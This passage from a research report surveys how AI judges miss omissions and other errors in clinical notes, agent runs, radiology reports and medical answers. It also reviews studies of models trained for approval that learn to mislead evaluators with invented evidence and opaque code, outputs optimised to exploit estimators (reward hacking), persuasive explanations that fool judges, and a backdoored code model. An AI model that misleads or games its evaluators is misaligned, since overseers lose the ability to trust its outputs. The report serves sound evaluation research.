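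Fox and colleagues cite a test outside medicine, AbsenceBench (2025), that found the same weakness. Models compared an original document with an edited version. They detected insertions with an F1 of 86.2% to 99.5%, depending on the kind of document, but did an average of 56.9% worse on omissions. Putting a visible marker at each gap recovered much of the loss. An evaluator can't use this fix, because placing the markers requires already knowing where the omissions are.

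People may not share this weakness. In another study that Fox and colleagues cite, physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients and caught roughly a quarter to a third of both the omissions and the factual errors planted in them. The task was different, so the comparison is only suggestive.

Changing the prompt did little to help the judges. One prompt that Fox and colleagues tested came from a judge already in commercial use and included an instruction not to treat omissions as errors. Deleting that instruction lowered detection from 16.4% to 13.1%. An explicit instruction to report important omissions raised it to 25.6%. The false-alarm rate was 12.1% with all three versions.

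### Listing the facts first

Two methods did better, and both list the transcript's facts before looking at the note. The first is a pipeline of separate model calls:

1. A model extracts the important facts from the transcript without seeing the note.
2. Another call drops weak or duplicate facts and grades the rest by severity, which leaves about 38 per note.
3. A judge decides whether each fact is in the note, and a further call re-examines the ones it marks as absent.
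4. The pipeline flags the note if any critical fact is absent.

The other method is a single prompt written by GEPA, a program that rewrites prompts and keeps the versions that score better. The prompt has the judge list the transcript's facts and then check the note for each one. It helped little until the researchers let the judge reason. After that, the judge gave nearly all sound notes 10 out of 10, so the researchers could flag any note that scored lower.

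| | Separate checks | Single prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Omissions detected | 24.6% | 36.9% |
| False alarms | 2.7% | 6.2% |
| Critical omissions detected | 39.7% | 58.9% |
| Omissions detected when a restatement survived | 0 of 57 | 4 of 57 |
| Paired discrimination, added or altered facts | 0.661 | 0.978 |
| Cost per note | $0.45 | $0.046 |
| What a flag contains | The missing fact and its severity | A score below 10 |

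The single-prompt results come from a majority vote over three runs. Both methods still missed most of the omissions. In 61 cases, the note still stated the omitted fact elsewhere. Such notes can still be flawed, because in 55 of them the remaining mention was under a different heading, and a doctor who looked for an allergy in the usual place could miss it. Without these 61 cases, detection rises to 31% for the separate checks and 44% for the single prompt.

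The list of facts alone accounts for only about a third of the pipeline's advantage in paired discrimination. On a held-out set of notes from Fox and colleagues, a judge that gave one overall score reached 0.570 on omissions. Adding the list to its prompt raised this to 0.634, while having it answer yes or no for each fact separately gave 0.786. Reasoning also helped, but a judge given the list and allowed to reason at length reached only 0.699.

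Detection also depends on how the answers are turned into a flag. Averaged over all facts, the share present was 0.953 in sound notes and 0.929 in notes with an omission, because one missing fact in 38 hardly changes an average. At a false-alarm rate of 2.1%, a threshold on the average detected 7.6% of omissions in the held-back notes. Flagging any absent critical fact detected 20.6% from the same answers. The severity grades are essential to this rule. A cruder method, which checked about 62 facts per note and flagged anything not fully covered, flagged 98.7% of sound notes.

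Unlike the ordinary judge, which tends to miss omissions, the pipeline is weak at detecting invented content. It measures the share of listed facts that are present, and adding an invented diagnosis doesn't lower that share. The pipeline therefore needs to be used alongside a faithfulness judge.

One objection is that the pipeline mirrors how the researchers built the test, partly with the same models. They reply that the cruder recipe, which used its own prompts and a different model to extract the facts, reached similar paired discrimination. A physician who was one of the paper's authors, but didn't know which method had given which verdict, also sided with the pipeline on all ten disputed notes. The lead author's company, Composo, sells evaluation tools and designed the pipeline, though it has released the test pairs, prompts and judgements for others to check.

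### What changed on real notes

In one of two checks on realism, Fox and colleagues compared results on their own pairs with results on physician-curated errors from the public MEDEC collection. For added or altered facts, the best of the eight designs had a paired discrimination of 0.939 on their own pairs and 0.827 on MEDEC. The drop is weak evidence of a transfer gap, because the MEDEC texts lack transcripts, which makes the task harder.

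The check on omissions is more informative. The researchers took 261 notes that three commercial products had written. A panel of models had confirmed an omission in 87 of them and found no fault in the other 174. Each judge kept the threshold from the constructed notes:

| Judge | Constructed notes: detection / false alarms | Real notes: detection / false alarms | Balanced accuracy, constructed | Balanced accuracy, real |
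|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of the eight designs | 8.3% / 6.5% | 29.9% / 9.8% | 51% | 60% |
| Separate checks | 24.6% / 2.7% | 51.7% / 22.4% | 61% | 65% |
| Single prompt | 36.9% / 6.2% | 85.1% / 44.2% | 65% | 70% |

None of the thresholds transferred. A developer who expected the single prompt to flag 6% of sound notes would have seen it flag 44%. The rate also varied from 30% to 71% across the three products, so even a threshold set on one product's notes could fail on another's.

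Yet balanced accuracy, calculated here from the paper's rates, was higher on the real notes for all three judges, and their order stayed the same. The constructed test therefore predicted which judge would do best, but not how often it would flag notes. The higher accuracy doesn't show that natural omissions are easier to find, because the 87 flawed notes contained 284 confirmed faults of all kinds, an average of more than three each, so a judge had several reasons to flag them.

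The separate checks also marked more facts as absent from real notes, an average of 2.0 per note compared with 1.1 for constructed notes. Some notes in the "sound" group probably omitted facts too, so the false-alarm rates are upper limits.

With a new threshold, the single prompt detected 32.2% of the real notes with omissions, with a false alarm rate of 5.2%. The researchers chose this threshold on the same notes, so the result may slightly overstate the prompt's performance. The separate checks can name the missing fact. In 34 of the 45 flagged notes with a confirmed omission, the named fact matched the panel's finding in a rough word comparison.

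### Skipped checks by clinical agents

An agent working in a medical record system can also skip a step without its answer showing the omission. Ghafouri tested this in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) with MedAgentBench, a benchmark in which agents look up results and place orders in a simulated record system. She took 193 correct runs, 137 by agents and 56 scripted, and made 416 copies with one fault each. Six open-weight models then judged every run.

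The table compares three ways of catching the faults. The benchmark's grader checks retrieved information against reference answers and applies rules to orders. A separate rule-based checker examines the steps using the full record. The last column shows the majority vote of the six judges, which received all the steps, the system's responses and the agent's reasoning.

| Injected fault | Runs | Grader | Rule-based checker | Judges' majority |
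|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong patient | 60 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Dose ten times too high or low | 18 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong unit | 60 | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| Ignored laboratory result | 60 | 100% | 100% | 85% |
| Skipped laboratory check | 38 | 0% | 100% | 95% |
| Misreported value | 60 | 100% | 70% | 35% |
| Action reported but not done | 60 | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Wrong medical code | 60 | 100% | 0% | 100% |
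| All | 416 | 91% | 71% | 87% |

The grader accepted all 38 runs in which the agent placed an order without first doing the required laboratory check. Having a reference didn't help, because the answer and the order were both still correct. The rule-based checker and the judges together caught 97% of all faults. That figure is incomplete without the checker's false-alarm rate, which this design can't measure. Ghafouri used the checker to select the correct runs, so it could never flag one of them.

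The judges did far better on skipped checks than the judges of clinical notes did on omissions. One likely reason is that the order stays in the record, so a judge can look for what justified it. The runs were also short, with at most eight rounds. But the 95% figure overstates how well the judges told faulty runs from correct ones. On faults that involve missing steps, their average detection rate exceeded their false-alarm rate on the matching correct runs by at most 74 percentage points. Since their average detection rate on skipped checks was also 95%, they must have flagged at least a fifth of the correct versions.

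Skipped checks that occur naturally may be harder for judges to catch. Among 587 unaltered runs that the grader accepted, the checker found nine in which the agent correctly placed no order but never looked up the result that would justify that decision. These runs contain no order that might make a judge suspicious. Ghafouri didn't report how the judges handled them.

The judges' performance depended heavily on what they were shown. With only the final answer, they flagged 56% of correct runs and couldn't recognise faults that left the answer unchanged. The system's responses were especially useful for misreported values, because a judge needs them to check the reported number. Adding the agent's own reasoning then made misreported values harder to detect.

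These values were the most frequently missed fault, even though the wrong number was visible. In nine of 40 "safe" verdicts that Ghafouri examined, the judge noted that the number contradicted the record but still passed the run. Better error detection wouldn't have helped in those cases, because the judge had already found the discrepancy and treated it as unimportant. MedGemma missed four of nine tenfold overdoses despite its medical training, while the other five judges missed none.

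### Miscounted errors in radiology reports

A judge can also detect that something is wrong but miscount the errors, which matters if a developer uses its counts for error-count ranking. *Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation* (Bologna, Wilkens and colleagues, 2026) compared judges' counts with those of experts. The judges see a reference report, so the study doesn't test reference-free estimation, which should be harder.

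The RadEval dataset has three candidate reports for each of 148 chest X-ray studies, with expert counts of the significant errors in each report. Most judges found too many errors when the experts had marked fewer than six and too few when they had marked more than six. Suppose a judge counts four errors in a report with two, and seven in a report with ten. It ranks the reports correctly but shrinks the difference between them from eight errors to three. Its scores could correlate well with the experts' and still be wrong about how bad each report is.

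Some of this pattern would appear even with an unbiased judge, because expert counts aren't perfect. In some reports with unusually high counts, the experts will have marked too many errors, and the judge's lower count may be closer to the truth.

Bologna and colleagues also injected one, two or three errors into reports from another dataset, RaTE-Eval, so they knew the true number. The judges found most of the added false findings, but they undercounted omissions when the researchers had removed more than one finding. With GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, the rank correlation between its counts and the true numbers was 0.87 to 0.91 for false findings and 0.74 to 0.75 for missing ones.

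On RadEval's expert-marked errors, the correlations for these two types were only 0.52 to 0.59, with no clear advantage for false findings. The datasets and ranges of counts differ, so the drop isn't a clean measure of the transfer gap. But it does suggest that accuracy in counting one to three injected errors poorly predicts accuracy in counting the errors in ordinary reports. The gap between the two types may also be narrower partly because the reference report gives a judge a list of findings to look for.

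Bologna and colleagues also trained one evaluator, a Qwen3 model, on about 1,500 reports with expert scores from RaTE-Eval. Its scores had a correlation of 0.578 with the experts' on other RaTE-Eval reports, higher than any prompted judge's, but only 0.185 on RadEval. Training on human scores of real reports didn't ensure that the evaluator worked well on a new dataset, just as training on human labels hadn't for news summaries.

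### Errors that medical rubrics don't cover

A rubric lists criteria for an answer, such as "advises the patient to seek urgent care". A judge checks each criterion and adds up the points. This method needs no reference answer, but whoever writes the rubric has to anticipate what a good answer contains and what could go wrong.

Farrow, Li and colleagues tested how well this works on medical answers in their 2026 paper *When Rubrics Fail* (which shares its main title with the paper on pictures of clothes). They had OpenAI's o3 answer questions from three medical benchmarks, then had another model insert one error into each copy of an answer. The 13 types of error included wrong doses, missed contraindications and invented evidence. Twelve clinical reviewers read a sample of 117 pairs of original and altered answers, with two reviewers per pair, and in 80.3% of reviews they judged that the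 error would change the diagnosis or treatment.

The flawed answer most often tied with the original on all three benchmarks, and sometimes it scored higher. Paired discrimination was best on HealthBench, at 0.599, and close to chance on HealthBench Professional. HealthBench's longer rubrics may explain some of the difference, since they average 11.45 criteria per question, compared with 2.16 on HealthBench Professional.

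Rubrics did best on errors that their writers could foresee, such as telling someone with a serious symptom to wait. Wrong doses and numerical thresholds were among the errors that rubrics detected least well, although reviewers strongly agreed that such errors could change a patient's care. A rubric may give a point for recommending the right drug but have no criterion for the dose. In one example, a dose a hundred times too high left the score almost unchanged.

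A smaller test on MedHallu, a collection of paired correct and hallucinated answers, showed the importance of specific facts more clearly. The most detailed rubrics, written by a model with access to information about the correct answer, scored 0.792 on the hardest pairs. Removing the criteria that checked particular facts lowered the score to 0.662 and raised ties from 3.6% to 39%.

The researchers tried two remedies. One, adding a criterion for each known type of error, raised detection to 90.6% for invented evidence and 61.8% for wrong treatments. But the judge then often labeled real evidence as invented, particularly studies published after its training data ended.

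The other remedy was to split each answer into claims and search for evidence on each one. On 380 pairs that had tied under the rubrics, this caught about 78% of the injected errors, but it also flagged claims in 55.3% of the original answers. Nobody had checked the originals, so some of those flags may be correct. The test left out omissions, which provide no claim to look up.

### Which failures recur

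Judges also have trouble noticing missing content outside medicine. Besides AbsenceBench, Fox and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which models reviewed lists of acceptable answers. With a single reviewer, the models caught wrong items added to a list six to seven times as often as items removed from it. However, those omissions were also planted.

Tests on natural errors outside medicine leave this question open. The tests on FaithBench's news summaries and the real peer reviews cover unsupported or contradicted content, not omitted facts. A judge could do well on either and still miss that "Loans will renew automatically" leaves out the condition in the library notice.

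A single error also tends to have little effect on a total score. It changed the average over a note's facts by about two points and often left a medical rubric's score unchanged. The severity rule for clinical notes avoids this by letting one missing critical fact decide the verdict. The rule works only if that fact is on the list, and the medical rubrics similarly lacked items covering wrong doses.

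More reasoning does not reliably fix the problem. It raised paired discrimination on omitted clinical facts from 0.570 to 0.670, but did not help when the prompt included eight worked examples about omissions. With one of the radiology prompts, the correlation between Claude Opus's scores and the experts' fell from 0.449 at the low reasoning setting to 0.200 at the high setting.

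## Outputs that are optimised or written to mislead

Nobody chose the flawed clinical notes and radiology reports for their ability to get past a judge. Other flawed outputs come from a process that favours mistakes an evaluator will miss. This can happen in three ways:

- **Training for approval.** A developer rewards a model when people, or a model that imitates them, approve of its answers. The model can become more convincing without becoming more correct.
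- **Optimising for the estimator.** A developer keeps the outputs with the highest estimator scores, or uses the scores as a training reward. This favours whatever the estimator overrates.
- **Writing to deceive.** A person or a prompted model starts from a wrong answer and makes the best case for it.

Most of the evidence is indirect, because researchers have hardly tested estimators trained on injected errors in any of these situations. The main study of training for approval used human evaluators. MetricX-24, which was trained partly on synthetic errors, is the nearest example of an estimator that a developer optimised against. CriticGPT reviewed code containing bugs that contractors had deliberately made subtle, but the tests with persuasive arguments used prompted LLM judges.

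### Why injected errors may be poor preparation

Suppose an injector changes one word in a summary of the library notice (both examples here are invented):

> The library will close on 3 June for six months of roof repairs and reopen in mid-July.

The sentence contradicts itself, because the reopening date still fits a closure of six weeks. Now compare an answer that defends the same mistake:

> The library will close on 3 June for six months. The £240,000 budget covers a complete new roof, and work on that scale has to continue through the autumn.

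This version is consistent and includes a correct figure from the notice. The made-up reason also makes six months sound likely.

Most injected errors look like accidents. A swapped name or a random word often makes a sentence clumsier or clashes with surrounding text that still fits the original. An estimator can learn to rely on these signs of error, and error-count ranking may encourage this because each extra edit tends to make the text rougher. Supporting detail and a confident tone are usually as common in the sound copies as in the flawed ones, so training doesn't teach the estimator to penalise them.

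This is only an argument, and an estimator that really compares each claim with the notice should catch "six months" whatever explanation comes with it. A direct test would be to train an estimator on injected errors, then give it the same wrong claims with and without a supporting explanation. Neither Goyal and Durrett nor Lin and colleagues ran such a test.

### A higher pass rate with no gain in correctness

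In a hypothetical case, a company's model writes 1,000 answers a week, 200 of them wrong. An estimator passes 95% of the right answers and 15% of the wrong ones. The company then trains the model on the estimator's scores. The model still gets 200 answers wrong each week, but the estimator now passes 60% of them.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers that pass | 760 of 800 | 760 of 800 |
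| Wrong answers that pass | 30 of 200 | 120 of 200 |
| Overall pass rate | 79% | 88% |
| Share of passed answers that are wrong | 3.8% | 13.6% |

The pass rate is the only one of these figures the company can see without labelling answers, and it has improved. If the company assumes that the estimator still passes 95% of right answers and 15% of wrong ones, it will calculate that the model is now right 91% of the time and that only 1.5% of passed answers are wrong.

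Labelling a random 100 of the passed answers would probably expose the problem, since about 14 would be wrong instead of 4. But this works only if the labellers can recognise the mistakes.

### Models trained for human approval

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether people can detect failures in such outputs. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a reward model usually stands in for the human judges, as it did for CriticGPT. The study's language models had 7 billion parameters and are long out of date.

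The first task was to answer a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens by choosing between two answers and arguing for the choice. Wen and colleagues tried two reward models for this task, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two models' replies. The second task was programming, where a program earned the reward if it passed the problem's two simplest tests. This imitated the human evaluators, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study. The reward's correlation with human verdicts was 0.59, close to the correlation of 0.63 between different people's verdicts.

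For each task, people judged outputs on 250 questions from before and after training. The 35 readers had three minutes per answer. The 10 student programmers had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Correctness barely changed with training, but approval rose:

| Task and reward | Change in human approval | Wrong outputs approved, before | Wrong outputs approved, after |
|---|---|---|---|
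| Questions, judgements of arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The last two columns cover only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it failed can't explain the increase.

The question-answering model already invented evidence before training, but some of it was irrelevant or nonsensical. After training, the invented evidence was more convincing, and the model's arguments were less often self-contradictory. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read, so the evaluators relied more on their own tests. In one example, its program passed every test the evaluators wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of them.

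Wen and colleagues report a result that resembles a transfer gap between deliberately planted faults and faults that nobody planted. Earlier researchers had trained a model to write flawed programs whenever a trigger appeared, and had detected these programs almost perfectly (an AUC of 0.993) with a probe, a simple classifier applied to a model's internal activity. Wen and colleagues found that a similar probe did little better than chance on wrong programs from their own model, where the faults had not been planted. A probe isn't an estimator, however, because it needs access to the generator's internals.

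### Doubts about the experiment

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems in the study's code. In the question-answering task, the reward models never saw the passage, so they could reward an argument only for how it sounded. The language model saw a passage cut so short that, according to GPT-4o, 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. Without that information, a model can do little except argue better. About a third of the programming prompts were also cut short.

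Chandna and colleagues repeated the Chatbot Arena experiment but gave both models the full passage, switched to the newer Llama 3.1, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed at about 50% in the original experiment. When they went back to the shortened passages but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose.

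They repeated only one of the three set-ups and didn't rerun the human evaluation. They also accept that training for approval can create an incentive to mislead. Wen and colleagues told them that the limited information was part of the design, because human evaluators often have limited information too, but the paper doesn't mention this. The original study is still good evidence that hurried people can approve more wrong answers after such training, but weak evidence of how often ordinary RLHF has this effect.

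### Outputs optimised for an estimator

Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022), in *On the Limitations of Reference-Free Evaluations of Generated Text*, give a general reason to expect trouble. A text generator, like an estimator, gives each possible output y a score f(x, y) for its source x, and then searches for the best one. Anyone who has the estimator can therefore search for

y\* = argmax f(x, y)

which is the output that the estimator scores highest for that source. The search doesn't require a reference, so a developer can run it on every request. If the estimator were perfect, y\* would be the best possible output. With an imperfect estimator, the search also finds its mistakes.

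In one example from the paper, the German source says that a man isn't ill but has "einen mächtigen Kater". *Kater* means both "hangover" and "tomcat". Prism-src, an estimator that scores a translation by the probability a translation model assigns to it, gave "one powerful cat" a better score (−0.4) than the human version, "quite a hangover" (−1.6).

Deutsch and colleagues also had a translation model produce a set of candidate translations and kept the one that COMET-QE, an estimator trained on human ratings, scored highest. For German–English, this raised the average COMET-QE score to 0.478, 38% above the best entry in the 2019 WMT competition. Yet outputs optimised for the three estimators in the study were often average or worse on metrics that use references. On one set of news articles, summaries optimised for the estimator QuestEval were among the worst by word overlap with human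 summaries.

Nobody rated the optimised outputs by hand, and reference-based metrics have their own faults, so the outputs' true quality is uncertain. None of the three estimators had been trained on injected errors. Deutsch and colleagues conclude that developers shouldn't use reference-free scores to measure progress, but can use them to flag translations that may need correction. Flagging is safer as long as nobody has optimised the translations for the estimator that flags them.

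MetricX-24 is closer to the estimators this report covers, because its training data included synthetic translations with missing text. It still led to reward hacking when used as the only reward, so *Mending the Holes* adds two checks. One aligns the words of the source and the translation, and lowers the reward for missing or extra content. The other withholds any positive reward if the translation is in the wrong language. Training on deliberately shortened translations therefore hadn't removed the need for a separate check on missing words. But MetricX-24 had learned mostly from human ratings, so this failure is weak evidence about training on injected errors.

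### What people thought of the optimised translations

Translation competitions provide human ratings of systems that may have benefited from this kind of optimisation. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) compares an automatic ranking with a human one. For most language pairs, the automatic ranking combined two LLM judges, a trained estimator and two trained metrics that use references. Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in the automatic ranking for all but one language pair. Human raters placed it considerably below the top systems, while Gemini 2.5 Pro was in their winning group for 14 pairs.

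Shy-hunyuan-MT still did best overall among open models with at most 20 billion parameters, but the automatic ranking had overrated it, even though two of the five measures used references. The organisers had warned of a bias towards systems that re-rank by estimated quality, and they found that some entrants had used the prompt of the ranking's own LLM judges as a training reward. This doesn't establish that such methods gave Shy-hunyuan-MT its lead.

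*You Cannot Feed Two Birds with One Score* describes an earlier case.

The system came from Unbabel, a translation company, and the 2025 paper describes it as clearly optimised for Comet, a family of trained metrics. The system led the automatic scores, but human raters judged other systems better. According to the paper, accuracy and naturalness conflict once systems are good, so tuning for a measure of accuracy makes translations less natural. If that is right, the optimised translations were stiffer than their scores implied, which is a milder fault than hiding errors.

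Tuning on an estimator can also bring real improvements. In work published in the *Proceedings of the Tenth Conference on Machine Translation* (2025), Direct Quality Optimization trained a translation model on an estimator's preferences, and human evaluation confirmed the gains. Whether tuning brings real improvements may depend on how far a developer pushes the optimisation, but none of these comparisons had people rate outputs from different degrees of optimisation.

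### Wrong answers with plausible explanations

In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) kept each answer fixed and changed only its explanation. The questions were about medical images, charts and pictures that tend to cause hallucinations. Fourteen prompted judges saw the image and question but no reference answer. The main set had 96 wrong and 84 right answers, all written by GPT-5.4 mini.

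| Explanation | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| Plain justification | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 28.6% | 11.7% |
| Deliberately persuasive argument | 29.9% | 12.6% |

Deliberately persuasive text misled the judges no more than a plain justification did. Across 41 styles of argument, how persuasive the wording sounded did not correlate with how much it misled them. Generic text that didn't support the answer made judges slightly more likely to reject that answer, so the misleading effect depended on support for the specific answer, not on extra length.

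The explanations made judges more likely to accept both correct and wrong answers, but did not clearly change how well they told the two apart. Overall accuracy fell by less than two points, so most of the effect is not visible in that measure. If these judges checked the invented company's 1,000 answers, plain justifications would raise the pass rate from 73% to 84%, but the share of passed answers that are wrong would rise only from 15.8% to 16.7%. The main harm would be an inflated pass rate. A stricter threshold could correct for that if every answer came with an explanation, but if only some did, a single threshold would favour the answers with explanations.

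Results also varied widely between judges. Rejection of wrong answers fell by about 20 points for the open models, but rose slightly for Gemini 3.1 Pro and by 6 to 11 points for GPT-5.6 Luna. Luna was, however, swayed on a separate set of images. Knowing the answer only partly protected the judges. On 70 easy questions, which they answered correctly 93.2% of the time, persuasive arguments lowered their rejection of wrong answers from 84% to 77%.

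The same weakness appears in text-only evaluation. *Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025) tested 14 LLM judges on mathematics and found all of them susceptible to persuasive wording, which often raised the scores they gave to wrong solutions.

### Harder examples, the source and independent checks

A developer could train the estimator on errors that are harder to detect. The best evidence that this helps comes from CriticGPT, whose training on deliberately subtle bugs also helped it with natural ones. But difficult examples aren't enough by themselves. A fact-checker trained only on ANLI, whose examples people wrote to fool models, reached just 59.9% balanced accuracy on natural errors. Neither result involved errors with persuasive support. A developer could add such support by attaching a plausible explanation to both the sound and the flawed version of each text, much as Kryściński and colleagues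 added noise to both. The presence of an explanation then wouldn't help predict the label.

Access to the source helps an estimator as well. When Cai and colleagues replaced the images with blank ones, judges became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones in 40 of 44 combinations of judge and explanation. The experiment by Chandna and colleagues also suggests that access helps, but they gave the full passage to both the reward model and the language model, so it can't show how much the reward model's access contributed.

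However, an evaluator can have the source and still fail to use it. Cai and colleagues' judges saw the images but were still swayed. Wen and colleagues' readers had the passage, but at 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,700 words, it was far longer than most people can read in three minutes. Checking facts one by one, from a list made before the judge sees the output, might keep the judge's attention on the source, but Fox and colleagues tested that method on omissions, not persuasive errors.

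Telling the judge to be conservative raised rejection of wrong answers by 25% relative to the rate with persuasive explanations, and having it answer the question first raised rejection by 13%. The instruction to be conservative raised the rate by 22.7 points for one Gemma model but slightly lowered it for an InternVL model, so developers would need to test the instruction on the judge they plan to use.

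A second evaluator is useful only if it makes different mistakes from the first. Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) found in *Adding Chocolate to MINT* that using one metric to filter training data or choose translations also distorts the scores of related metrics. Their correction for this distortion ranked translations and systems more accurately than leading metrics in most of the language pairs they tested.

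Adding more LLM judges may not provide independence either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares a decision model called Jev with juries of LLMs. On 83 cases in which Jev was confidently wrong, the median verdict of three LLM judges was the same wrong answer 82 times. Some of the reference labels may have been wrong, since labelling mistakes would also produce this agreement. But none of the juries was clearly more accurate than the best single judge.

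There is better evidence for other kinds of checks. Human raters corrected the automatic ranking of Shy-hunyuan-MT. When Wen and colleagues rewarded their models for true correctness instead of apparent correctness, the models became more accurate, and their remaining mistakes misled people far less often. For programs, they checked true correctness by running all of a problem's tests, an average of 34, instead of only the two simplest.
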